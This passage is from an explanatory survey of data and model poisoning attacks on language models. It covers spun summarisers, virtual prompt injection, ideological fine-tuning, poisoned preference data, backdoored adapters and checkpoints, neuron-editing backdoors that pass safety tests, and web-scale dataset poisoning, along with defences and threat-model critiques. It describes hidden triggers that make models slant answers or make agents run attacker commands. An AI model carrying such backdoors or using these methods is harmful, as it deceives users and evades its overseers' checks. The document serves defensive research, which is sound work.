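The input doesn't appear on the right-hand side either, so a stock tirade against the politician would score as highly as a hostile summary of the article the user supplied, even though the tirade would reveal the attack at once. For an attack to be useful, the model must do what the user asked, and its output must have the property the attacker wants.

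The privacy attack fits neither type well. It succeeds if the attacker correctly guesses what was in the victim's training data, and that guess can't be scored from the output text alone. Its poison behaviour is a pattern in the model's probabilities, which a person reading the answers might never see.

### How to spin a summary

The idea of a meta-task comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*. They use "spin" in its public-relations sense. A spun summariser works normally until an article mentions a chosen name, then produces a summary that still fits the article but is also positive, insulting or whatever else the attacker wants. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that nobody can spin a classifier this way. If a review has only one correct label, any other label is wrong.

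Gu and colleagues could relabel a picture of a stop sign instantly, but an attacker who wants a model to write positive summaries of every article about a new politician would have to write thousands of summaries to train it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided this by changing the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes, so their main attack is model poisoning.

1. The attacker copies articles and summaries from an ordinary dataset and replaces a name in each copy with the trigger name. The summaries aren't slanted.
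2. The summariser reads an article and, for each position in the summary, computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary.
3. A second model scores the result. For positive spin, this was a ready-made classifier that judges whether reviews are positive or negative. It normally reads words, but choosing definite words would break the mathematical link between the score and the summariser's weights, which training needs. The classifier instead receives a weighted average of the numerical representations of all the words at each position.
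4. Training adjusts the summariser to improve the score and leaves the scoring model unchanged. Words that make the summary sound positive become more probable.

A summariser trained only on this score would soon stop summarising, so the full objective has four parts:

$$\ell=\alpha L_{\text{task}}^{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{spin}}^{\text{trigger}}+\frac{1}{c}\Big(\alpha L_{\text{task}}^{\text{trigger}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{opposite}}^{\text{clean}}\Big)$$

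Each $L$ is an error that training is meant to reduce. The first term rewards accurate summaries of ordinary articles. When the trigger is present, the second term rewards the desired sentiment and the third rewards accuracy. The fourth pushes summaries of ordinary articles towards the opposite sentiment, so that the spin doesn't appear in them. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between summarising and spin, and $c$ reduces the weight of the last two terms.

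When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov dropped the last two parts, almost every triggered summary scored as positive, but its overlap with the human-written summary fell to nearly zero. The output met the attacker's condition but was no longer a summary, which is the stock tirade in practice. An attack that wouldn't fool anyone can therefore still score 100% on the meta-task.

With all four parts in place, the results on BBC news articles were more modest. The summariser was BART-base, which has 140 million parameters. The last column gives ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with the human-written one. The original model scored 41.7.

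| Property the attacker wanted | Original model | Spun model, no trigger | Spun model, trigger | ROUGE-1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 40.2 |
| Toxicity | 31.3% | 31.3% | 48.9% | 40.3 |
| Implies "success" | 14.6% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 38.8 |

About a third of the summaries meant to be positive were not. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that the spin depends on where the trigger appears in the article, and that some news is too grim for a summary to be both positive and coherent.

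The small fall in ROUGE-1 shows that the summaries stayed on topic, but it doesn't show whether they were fair. In its summary of an article about an escaped lion, the model with positive spin called the animal "badass", yet this summary scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 than the original model's.

The gains are also open to doubt, because the same classifier trained the summariser and then scored it. Part of the improvement may come from quirks of the classifier that a human reader wouldn't notice. It's also odd that a classifier found toxicity in 31% of ordinary summaries of BBC news. In another experiment, positive spin raised a text generator's score from 48.3% to 94.4%. In the published samples, the model did this by repeatedly inserting the word "fantastic", even into a story about a killing.

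The fourth part of the objective can also have side effects. In a test on American patents, among summaries without the trigger, the share that were positive fell from 83.6% to 44.3%. A customer who compared the spun model with a clean one might have noticed the drop.

### Slant through instruction data

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered it circular to generate slanted summaries automatically, because that was the goal of their attack. Two years later, an attacker could ask a commercial language model to write them. Yan and colleagues and Shu and colleagues both did this, so they needed no special training objective. Their attacks poison only the training data, and the victim trains the model in the usual way.

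In virtual prompt injection, the attacker chooses a set of inputs $\mathcal X_t$, such as all questions about a politician, and a hidden instruction $p$, such as to describe that politician negatively. The poisoned model $M$ should then behave like this:

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{a response to } x \text{ with } p \text{ added} & \text{if } x\in\mathcal X_t\\ \text{a response to } x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

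The instruction $p$ appears nowhere in the training data. The poisoned examples pair ordinary questions with answers that follow $p$, and the model has to infer the rule that connects them. $p$ is a convenient way to specify a meta-task because it describes the property the attacker wants in plain language. It doesn't measure that property, so Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the topic.

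They attacked Alpaca, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, instruction-tuned on about 52,000 examples. They replaced 520 of these examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones and tested the model on 200 new questions per topic. The table gives the share of negative answers.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, user types the instruction | Poisoned Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
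| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

The poisoned model was never given the instruction, but it followed it more reliably than the clean model did with the instruction in its input. Yan and colleagues suggest that abortion was the hardest topic because the pretraining data already contained a lot of discussion of it, whereas OpenAI was still fairly new.

Poisoning 0.1% of the data, or 52 examples, turned 40% of the model's answers about Biden negative. Poisoning 26 examples turned 26% negative, and adding more than 520 made no further difference. Some test questions left little room for slant because they asked only for a fact, such as which president Biden had served under. A 100% success rate would therefore have been a bad sign for the attacker, because the model would have been giving hostile answers to questions that didn't call for an opinion.

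GPT-4 rated the clean model's answers about Biden 7.3 out of 10 and the poisoned model's 5.3, while the rating for general questions barely changed. The stronger model that had written the poisoned answers showed a similar drop in rating when it followed the same instruction openly, so the lower rating probably reflects the bias itself.

Shu and colleagues wanted the brand name or the refusal to appear in answers to questions on any topic. They poisoned 1% to 10% of 52,000 examples and trained OPT models, released in 2022, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models mentioned the brand more often, but the middle-sized model learned to refuse fastest, so size alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is.

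They used GPT-3.5 to judge the responses and counted a refusal only if it gave a reason. For comparison, they also poisoned models with one fixed refusal sentence that gave no specific reason. As the share of this poison rose, the models increasingly refused without explaining why, so the number of counted refusals fell. A reader who saw only the graph could mistake this for the models becoming more helpful.

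A third experiment tested political slant. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 prompts on six topics in American politics. In the main runs, they trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers about one topic, all with the same leaning. GPT-4 then classified the trained models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and each model's average was its bias score.

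The slant spread to other topics. After training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, GPT-3.5 also leaned strongly to the right on science. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants to change a model's answers on only one topic, since people might notice the change elsewhere. But it also means that a general political shift would take less data than expected.

Fendley and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that 100 to 500 slanted examples are enough. Those numbers come from a smaller test on Llama-2-7B alone, with training data about gender and sexuality. In that test, 100 left-leaning examples moved the model's immigration score from roughly neutral to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning examples hardly changed it, although they clearly shifted the answers on race and the economy.

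In these runs the slanted examples also made up all of the training data, a poison rate of 100%, so the results can't be compared directly with Yan and colleagues' 52 examples among 52,000. When Chen and colleagues mixed slanted examples into a large ordinary dataset, at about 2%, the model still shifted substantially, but that took 1,000 examples. They note that they didn't try to reproduce how a malicious contributor would get such data into a real model.

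GPT-4 wrote the slanted answers and judged the results, so the scores could partly reflect phrases that GPT-4 associates with each side. Chen and colleagues checked this with a separate political questionnaire that has its own scoring method, and found shifts in the same directions. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) later fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 towards several positions between the progressive left and the conservative right. They too found that fine-tuning changed the models' politics considerably, while explicit prompts added little.

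All of these results are from 2021 to 2025, and the models are small or old by 2026 standards. The results show that each behaviour is possible, but the reported success rates aren't estimates for current systems. Even among the older models, Shu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B resisted brand insertion better than two earlier models of similar size at poison rates of 5% or less.

### Changing one word or the whole answer

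A local change affects only one part of the output, while a global change affects the output as a whole, such as its tone, language or political stance. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov similarly distinguish shifting the model's entire output distribution from inserting fixed positive words at certain points.

Concrete tasks and meta-tasks can each be local or global.

| | Local change | Global change |
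|---|---|---|
| Concrete task | Add a given web address | Replace every answer with the same refusal sentence |
| Meta-task | Include an insult somewhere | Make the whole summary hostile |

A local change is easier to undo. A company that knows about the web address can delete it from every answer and keep the rest. If a summary is hostile, the company would have to rewrite it, because the hostility may come from which facts the model included.

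A local change can do more harm than a global one. Changing one digit of a dose in a medical note can injure the patient, while an unfriendly tone throughout the note would probably do no harm. The right metric also depends on whether the change is local or global. One insult in a ten-page report may hardly change its average sentiment, so a researcher who wants to detect the insult has to score individual sentences.

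### Code and actions

The second attack by Yan and colleagues made Alpaca insert a harmless fixed line into Python programs. With 1% poisoned data, the line appeared in 39.6% of the poisoned model's answers to 164 programming problems and in none of the clean model's answers. It appeared in only 3% of the poisoned model's answers to questions about Java. The poisoned model solved no fewer problems than the clean one, though both solved fewer than one in seven.

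A real attacker would probably want the model to write code with a security weakness. The same weakness can take many forms, so a search for a fixed line would miss most of them. But researchers can run a program, which they can't do with a summary, so they can attack it and see whether the attack works without relying on another model's opinion of the text.

The usual tests for code don't show whether it is secure, because they check only whether a program gives the right results. A login page can accept every correct password, reject every wrong one and still let in an intruder who sends it an unusual string. A poisoned model that writes such a page has done both what the programmer asked and what the attacker wanted, as does a summariser poisoned to add spin.

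An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it, such as sending emails or running commands. Fendley and colleagues mention an attack whose developers used poisoned adapters to send phishing emails and run unintended scripts. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a model. The model still outputs text, but the text matters because of the actions it triggers.

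When a poisoned model acts as an agent, two outputs count as the same if they have the same effect. Two commands with different wording may delete the same file, so the attacker would accept either. Two emails whose addresses differ by one character may go to different people, perhaps only one of whom is the attacker. An agent may claim to have sent an email when it hasn't. To score such an attack, researchers have to check the outbox or the disk, since the text alone can mislead them.

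Actions also leave people less opportunity to intervene. A reader can disbelieve a slanted summary, but an agent may have sent an email before anyone looks. The harm may also come from a combination of steps. Copying a file into a folder and sharing a folder with a colleague are each harmless, but doing both may leak the file. The poison behaviour is then a property of the whole sequence of actions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) covers backdoors in such agents.

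### Is a keyword match also a meta-task?

Fendley and colleagues' two types of task overlap. Suppose the attacker wants the model's output to contain a certain string $s$. We can write the test for this as a function:

$$\phi_s(y')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y' \text{ contains } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This function takes an output and returns a number from 0 to 1, so it meets the definition of a meta-task, as does a test for a particular label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already defined their backdoors in this general way. In their account, an ordinary backdoor uses the same kind of check as a spun model, but a trivial one.

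A sentiment classifier, like a keyword match, is a fixed computation on a string of characters, though a much longer one, so saying that a keyword match looks at letters while a meta-task concerns meaning doesn't fully separate the two kinds of task. Many tests fall in between, such as testing for hostility by counting words from a list of 500 insults, or testing for German with a simple program that looks for common German words. The text generator that kept writing "fantastic" had a meta-task as its objective and nearly turned it into a concrete one.

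The difference is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much interpretation the check requires. The experiments above cover most of the range.

| Behaviour | Check the researchers used |
|---|---|
| A fixed line of code appears | Text search |
| The answer mentions a brand | Text search |
| The answer is a refusal that gives a reason | GPT-3.5 answers a multiple-choice question about it |
| The answer is negative about a topic | ChatGPT rates it as positive, neutral or negative |
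| The answer leans left or right | GPT-4 classifies it |

A behaviour's position in this table doesn't indicate how hard it is to plant. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the fixed line of code was harder to plant than negative sentiment. It began to appear only when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, ten times the rate that was enough to slant answers about Biden. They suggest that the line was hard to learn because it was unrelated to the programming problem and could appear anywhere in the program. A negative answer about a politician at least follows naturally from the question.

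We can't tell whether an attack conflicts with the user's request just from whether it makes the model perform a concrete task. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, a conventional backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer, while a spun model can still be right. But adding a web address to an answer is a concrete task, and the answer can still be entirely correct.

In practice, though, two laboratories that search the same answers for the same string will get the same count, while they may get different results if they measure sentiment with different models. A company can also change or withdraw the model used to judge sentiment. A defender who knows the string can search the training data for it, but this doesn't work when the poison consists of negative answers in varied wording.

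Even this advantage has limits, because defenders usually don't know the string. Yan and colleagues tried a defence that doesn't depend on it. They had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and discarded those with low ratings. This brought the inserted line of code, and the negative answers about Biden and OpenAI, down to about the level of a clean model, but it worked less well for abortion. The filter thus worked against a concrete task and some meta-tasks, probably because the poisoned answers in those cases didn't quite fit the questions.

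The two types also differ in how strongly a single output indicates tampering. Clean Alpaca never produced the fixed line of code in the test, so one appearance would be strong evidence. But it gave negative answers about OpenAI 6% of the time, so one such answer proves almost nothing, and an investigator would need to compare many answers with those of a clean model. The strength of the evidence depends on how often a clean model shows the behaviour, and the type of task is only a rough guide to that, since a clean model also sometimes mentions McDonald's.

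## What the attacker can reach and know

Someone who wants a chatbot to slant its answers about a politician could slip examples into a company's training data. They could also train a slanted chatbot themselves and offer it for download. Users may get the same answers either way, but the two attacks require different access and leave the company with different evidence.

### Poisoned data and poisoned models

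Fendley and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack that changes only the training data. The victim receives the data and trains the model with their own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure, for example by adding a term to the training objective, and may also change the data. The attacker then gives the victim the finished model.

Some attacks fall between these definitions. Suppose someone trains a public model in the ordinary way on slanted examples and uploads the result. They have changed only the data, but the victim receives a model. It makes more sense to call this model poisoning, because the victim never sees the examples and doesn't control the training. The same label fits an attack that edits a model's weights directly.

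Not everyone uses the terms this way. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses "model poisoning" for a hidden conditional instruction that a model has learned, as opposed to malicious code that comes with the model. This definition seems to include cases where the model's owner unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

An attacker who controls the training can try an attack more than once. Suppose an attack works in one training run out of five. Someone who poisons a company's data gets one run, so the chance of success is 20%. An attacker who trains the model can train ten versions and publish one that works. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The attacker can also run known detection tools on each version and discard any they flag. A modest success rate is therefore more reassuring in a study of data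 poisoning than in a study of model poisoning.

A low poison rate is also less significant in model poisoning, because an attacker who runs the training can choose any mixture of clean and poisoned data. An outsider who contributes to a dataset can't control how much clean data surrounds the poison. For some model poisoning attacks, Fendley and colleagues suggest measuring the share of training steps that the attacker poisons, though they warn that this may not be comparable with a share of the data.

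Data poisoning also has advantages for the attacker, because one poisoned dataset can affect every company that trains on it, and none of them has to choose the attacker's model. But the companies still have the poisoned examples, so they can in principle find them, delete them and train again. A company that downloaded a poisoned model has only the weights, so it can either stop using the model or try to train the behaviour out of it.

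### Adapters and downloaded checkpoints

A company that downloads a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) is a victim of model poisoning, even if it later fine-tunes the model on its own clean data. Many people could be exposed, since Fendley and colleagues report that the top four models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, had over 250 million downloads.

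Poisoned adapters belong in the same category. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the user keeps an original matrix of weights $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, the adapter adds only 65,536. The poison is entirely in $BA$, so $W$ can be unchanged from what its developer published, and a company that checks only the original model will miss the attack. Fendley and colleagues describe a defence that looks for unusual singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. It worked against the adapters that sent phishing emails.

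A file that is safe to open can still contain a poisoned model. Some file formats allow a checkpoint to run code on the computer that opens it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, notes that the SafeTensors format guards against this but does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that signatures and records of a model's origin make its history more transparent but do not establish that the model behaves safely. A developer could unknowingly sign a model that had learned a backdoor from a web page.

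### Pretraining data from the web

Anyone can publish a web page, but a poisoner also needs a developer to collect it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether someone with little money and no inside knowledge could ensure that a developer would collect their page.

The cost estimates by Carlini and colleagues concern image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. The maintainer publishes the list, and users download the images later. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and an attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

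"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten image datasets distributed as lists of URLs, looking in 2022 for expired domains that were for sale. By spending $1,000 on these domains, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, $60 would have been enough to control 0.01%, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

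An earlier attack needed about 0.01% of a dataset, but it assumed that the attacker controlled both images and captions. Someone who buys a domain controls only the images, so $60 may not be enough for a working attack.

An attacker could poison text datasets by timing edits to Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to enter a training dataset. But Wikipedia periodically publishes a snapshot of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot software went through them in a predictable order. An attacker could estimate when it would reach an article and edit the article just beforehand. Editors would soon correct the live page, but the snapshot would keep the malicious version. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

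They notified the maintainers of all ten image datasets, and six adopted the check they recommended. It uses hashes, or short file fingerprints, to confirm that an image hasn't changed since the maintainer listed it. It also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. For snapshots, they recommended visiting pages in a random order or waiting for moderators to correct recent edits. Their prices and success estimates therefore describe the web as it was in 2022. They knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

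A page that enters a snapshot must still pass the developer's filters. If a filter discarded three quarters of an attacker's documents, the attacker would have to publish 1,000 for 250 to remain, the number that Souly and colleagues planted. The backdoor must then persist through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

### Instruction data

Fewer people can reach instruction data. They include contributors to shared datasets, companies that sell training data and employees of the developer. They can write both the request and the response, so they can show the model exactly what to do. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* compares shared AI components with shared software. People can inspect software, but they often treat large datasets and pretrained weights as black boxes.

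Later preference training or reinforcement learning may weaken a backdoor. Fendley and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly reduced the effect of one attack that poisoned instruction data. But Microsoft's February article describes experiments at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

These results may be compatible. Later training can correct a bad answer if the model gives it during that training. If the trigger never comes up, the model may never show the behaviour, so the developer has nothing to penalise. If an attacker instead makes the model slant its answers to common questions, those questions may well appear in the preference data, where the developer can penalise the slanted answers.

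### Preference data

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a malicious annotator employed by the developer to compare responses. The annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret word and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. To simulate this, they altered part of an open dataset of about 42,500 conversations and trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

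The reward model was easy to poison. Without poisoning, it gave the safer response a higher score in about 75% of test pairs. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 0.5% of the conversations (212 of them), that share fell to 44% on requests containing the secret word. At 4% poisoning, it fell to about 30%. The model's accuracy on ordinary requests hardly changed, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

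The language model was much harder to poison. The attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, for the backdoor to survive both stages. The annotator can't write either of the two responses and doesn't directly control which of the language model's own responses the reward model later favours. The language model also has to produce harmful responses before training can reinforce them.

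The 5% figure depends on the developer reusing the annotators' requests during reinforcement learning. If the developer wrote new requests, the secret word might never appear at that stage. Rando and Tramèr needed less poison when they trained for longer or limited the attack to a single harmful topic.

Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) reported success with only about 1% of preference data, but their attacker wanted the model to mention a chosen person or organisation favourably or unfavourably, which is easier than making it comply with any harmful request. Their attacker could also insert whole pairs of responses, while Rando and Tramèr's annotator could only choose between the responses on offer. Neither percentage is therefore a general estimate of how much preference data an attacker must poison.

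Whether a single annotator could reach 5% depends on how the developer divides the work. If 50 annotators contributed equally, each would supply 2%, so three would have to cooperate. Rando and Tramèr also mention the simple precaution of having one person write the request and another rank the responses. Then an annotator working alone could not do both parts of the attack.

### Reinforcement learning

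A malicious annotator can influence reinforcement learning through the preference data used to train a reward model. If the developer scores outputs with a fixed rule instead, the attacker has to change the tasks, the correct answers or the scoring program. For example, someone who contributes programming problems to a shared collection could write a test that gives full marks to insecure programs.

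Here too, the model must produce an insecure program by itself before training can reinforce it. Once it does, each training example may look like an ordinary problem with an ordinary test.

There is less research on poisoning reinforcement learning with a fixed rule than on poisoning the earlier stages. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts previous attacks by the stage they poison and has no category for this one.

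### Released weights

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint doesn't have to get past a developer's data filters or post-training. An intruder may also be able to alter a checkpoint that a company built for its own use. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) describes how an attacker could do this by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network.

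Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that adds a backdoor without retraining the model. The researchers edited rarely active neurons to detect a trigger and make an agent output an attacker's command. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date, and the agent otherwise behaved normally in standard safety tests. An attacker needs write access to the stored weights, perhaps through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Microsoft said it hadn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

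Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the original model it came from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while implanting neurons tends to make large changes in a few places. But if an attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, the changes would presumably be spread out too, and the comparison might not reveal it. The comparison also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the original model.

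Microsoft suggests using AI agents to inspect weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, says the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He objects that Microsoft's article gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, and that finding experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an attacker trying to evade them.

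Two days after the Lazarus article, Microsoft published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a separate account of attacks on coding agents. It discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two ways to cause remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. A programmer whose agent runs such a command suffers the same harm in both cases.

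### Access at each stage

The table lists what each kind of attacker can change and what training usually follows. The order of the later stages varies between developers.

| Stage | Who could plausibly reach it | What they alter | Later training the attack must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining data | Anyone who can publish or edit pages that a developer collects | Text | The rest of pretraining, then all of post-training |
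| Instruction data | Contributors to shared datasets, data suppliers, employees | Requests and responses | Preference training, reinforcement learning and any fine-tuning by a customer |
| Preference data | Annotators, data suppliers, employees | Requests, the choice of the better response and sometimes the responses themselves | Reinforcement learning with the poisoned reward model, or later stages after direct preference optimisation |
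| Reinforcement learning | Suppliers of tasks or scoring programs, employees; annotators through the reward model | Tasks, correct answers or scores | The rest of that stage and any fine-tuning by a customer |
| Released weights | Anyone who publishes a checkpoint or adapter; intruders who can change stored weights | The weights | Only fine-tuning by a customer, if there is any |

The first four rows describe data poisoning if the attacker supplies only data. However, an employee who changes the scoring program has arguably changed the training procedure. The last row describes model poisoning.

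In data-poisoning attacks, the stage that outsiders can reach most easily is generally the one followed by the most further training. Released weights are an exception, because a stranger can upload a model that already contains a backdoor and may never be trained again. The attacker's difficulty is then getting people to download the model, which laboratory success rates don't measure.

### What the attacker knows

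Someone can have access to training data without knowing much about the model. For instance, an annotator may not know how many parameters it has. Conversely, a researcher may know the full recipe for an open model such as Olmo 3 without being able to change its training data.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an attacker's position and knowledge separately. But it counts training datasets as part of the supply chain and labels supply-chain attackers "white-box", meaning they know the system's internal details. This label fits an attacker who publishes a checkpoint better than one who edits a web page.

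Cinà and colleagues' older scheme has a separate heading for the attacker's knowledge. None of Fendley and colleagues' four attack specifications covers it, although it matters in several ways.

**Architecture.** The attacker may or may not know the network's design and weights. The attacker in *Poison Frogs* needed the weights to calculate a tiny change to an image. Many attacks on text generators need no such calculation, because an attacker can write a slanted answer about a politician without knowing which model will train on it. Lazarus does require the weights, but it may require less expertise than expected. ITPro reports that, according to Microsoft's article, an AI coding agent discovered most of the threat autonomously.

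**Training procedure.** Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers test the attack on that procedure. A real attacker might have to guess how often the developer will repeat each example, or whether the developer will reuse annotators' requests in reinforcement learning.

Extra knowledge doesn't always help an attacker. Rando and Tramèr simulated an attacker who poisoned only the conversations with the largest difference between the harmless and harmful responses. This attacker had nearly the same effect on the reward model as one who chose conversations at random.

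A chat template is the layout of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply, and it varies between developers. An attacker who poisons instruction data often doesn't need to know the template, because the developer's software adds the markers to each request and response. An attacker who poisons a web page has to guess the template or hope that what the model learns from an article will carry over to conversations. An attacker who publishes a poisoned checkpoint can test the attack with one template, but a customer may fine-tune the model with another.

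The **downstream task** is the task the victim will use the model for, such as sorting reviews or summarising medical notes. Fendley and colleagues discuss it in more detail than the other kinds of attacker knowledge.

### Task-aware and task-blind attacks

A task-aware attacker knows what task the victim will use the model for, while a task-blind attacker doesn't. Fendley and colleagues find that task-blind attackers often poison a pretrained model that they expect someone else to fine-tune, although some poison instruction data and rely on the poisoned behaviour spreading across tasks. Task-aware attackers often poison a dataset made for the task.

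An attacker who doesn't know the model's eventual task may not even know its possible outputs, as with the network that Gu and colleagues retrained on Swedish road signs. Some attackers therefore choose an untargeted attack, and Fendley and colleagues report that this can also help the attack survive fine-tuning.

Many papers don't state whether the attacker knows the task. In those cases, Fendley and colleagues infer the assumption from the experiment. They classify an attack as implicitly task-aware if the researchers train models on a poisoned dataset for one task and measure the attack's success on the same models. One of their examples is Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's spun summariser, which the two researchers trained and tested on summarisation. If researchers state the assumption in their threat model, the attack is explicitly task-aware or task-blind.

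This is a reasonable way to classify a paper, but it shows what researchers gave their attacker, which may be more than the attack requires. An attack tested only on summaries might also work on translations. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and call an attack task-blind after testing it on a few tasks they chose while designing it. Fendley and colleagues recommend that future papers state the attacker's knowledge explicitly, which would remove some of the guesswork.

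Attackers also differ in how much they know. One might know that a company will classify customer reviews, but not which reviews or labels it will use. With a general chatbot, even the company may not know the task in advance, because each user decides what to ask. The attacker slanting the chatbot doesn't need to know whether a user wants a summary, a poem or a list of facts, but does need to guess how people will ask about the politician.

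### Is the access realistic?

He et al. argue that research on poisoning language models often starts from an attacker who can already change the data, without explaining how the attacker gained that access. In 19 of the 30 entries in their table of earlier work, which lists some studies more than once, the attacker has partial access to the data and no access to the model. The attacks by Rando and Tramèr and by Baumgärtner et al. both fall into this group, even though the first attacker can only rank responses and the second can insert them.

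He and colleagues use Meta's data preparation for its Llama models to show why access may be difficult. Meta removed unsafe material, cleaned the text and filtered out low-quality documents. It also supervised the creation of instruction and preference data. Companies that fine-tune a model for their own use often have small datasets, which they can check more carefully.

The other part of the criticism is that many researchers poison one training stage and test the model at the end of that stage. But an attacker who poisons instruction data usually has no control over the preference training that follows, and users receive the model only after all training is complete. He and colleagues want researchers to test the finished model and to assume an attacker who can reach only one early stage.

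This second complaint is stronger. The argument about access shows that poisoning may be harder than many papers suggest, but it doesn't show that filters would stop it. Filters for unsafe or badly written text may accept a fluent article that misrepresents a politician. Keeping a dataset secret doesn't prevent poisoning either, because a developer can withhold its list of web pages and still collect pages that strangers wrote.

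Some studies answer part of the criticism. He and colleagues themselves cite Carlini and colleagues as an example of how to demonstrate access. Rando and Tramèr follow their attack from preference data through reinforcement learning and specify exactly what the annotator can do, but they assume an annotator could control enough of the data. Souly and colleagues show that a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, which makes access to pretraining data look easier. But they put those documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether an outsider could.

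Researchers have since paid more attention to later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows poison from pretraining through clean post-training to a working agent, which is close to the test He and colleagues asked for. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also examines how well backdoors in agents survive harmless post-training. The 2026 work on sequential poisoning also covers several stages, but it assumes more access because it involves attackers at more than one of them.

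The assumption that an attacker can release poisoned weights needs little justification, because anyone can upload a model, but an attacker who wants to alter a company's own checkpoint still has to break into its systems.

None of these studies follows poisoned text from a public web page, through a commercial developer's filters, and into a finished model. Outside researchers couldn't run that experiment without risking harm to a product that people use. A developer could run it safely with harmless text and a model it never released, but might not want to publish the result, because attackers could learn from it which pages got through.

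## Which data are poisoned and what sets the behaviour off

An attacker who wants a chatbot to slant its answers about a politician must choose which questions get slanted answers and whether to alter those questions. Fendley and colleagues call the chosen inputs the poison set and the alteration the trigger function. The poison set covers both training examples and the inputs the attacker wants to affect once the model is in use.

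An attacker can choose which examples to poison by searching for a name, or by a looser property such as whether a question is about politics. Attacks that insert a fixed word also require this choice. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), a paper on a defence, uses test attacks that put a trigger only into training examples that don't already have the target label. An attacker who wants negative reviews to be classified as positive gains little from relabelling reviews that are already positive.

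### One attack, two descriptions

The distinction between the poison set and the trigger depends partly on how we describe the attack. If an attacker applies a trigger function $\mathcal T$ to a poison set $P$, the model receives the altered inputs $\mathcal T(P)$. We could instead call these altered inputs the poison set and say that the trigger function leaves them unchanged. The model receives the same inputs under both descriptions, so testing it cannot show which one is right.

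We can describe the slanted chatbot in two ways. Either its poison set is all questions about the politician and nobody alters them, or its poison set is all questions and the trigger function inserts the politician's name.

The choice of description affects the measured success rate. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 real questions, of which 40 are about the politician, and the chatbot gives slanted answers to 20 of those 40, a success rate of 50%. Another researcher tests the same chatbot by inserting the politician's name into the other 960 questions, including requests for soup recipes, and gets 96 slanted answers, or 10%. Only the 50% figure describes what users will encounter, because users don't normally mention a politician when asking for a soup recipe. It is therefore more useful to describe the poison set as defined by topic.

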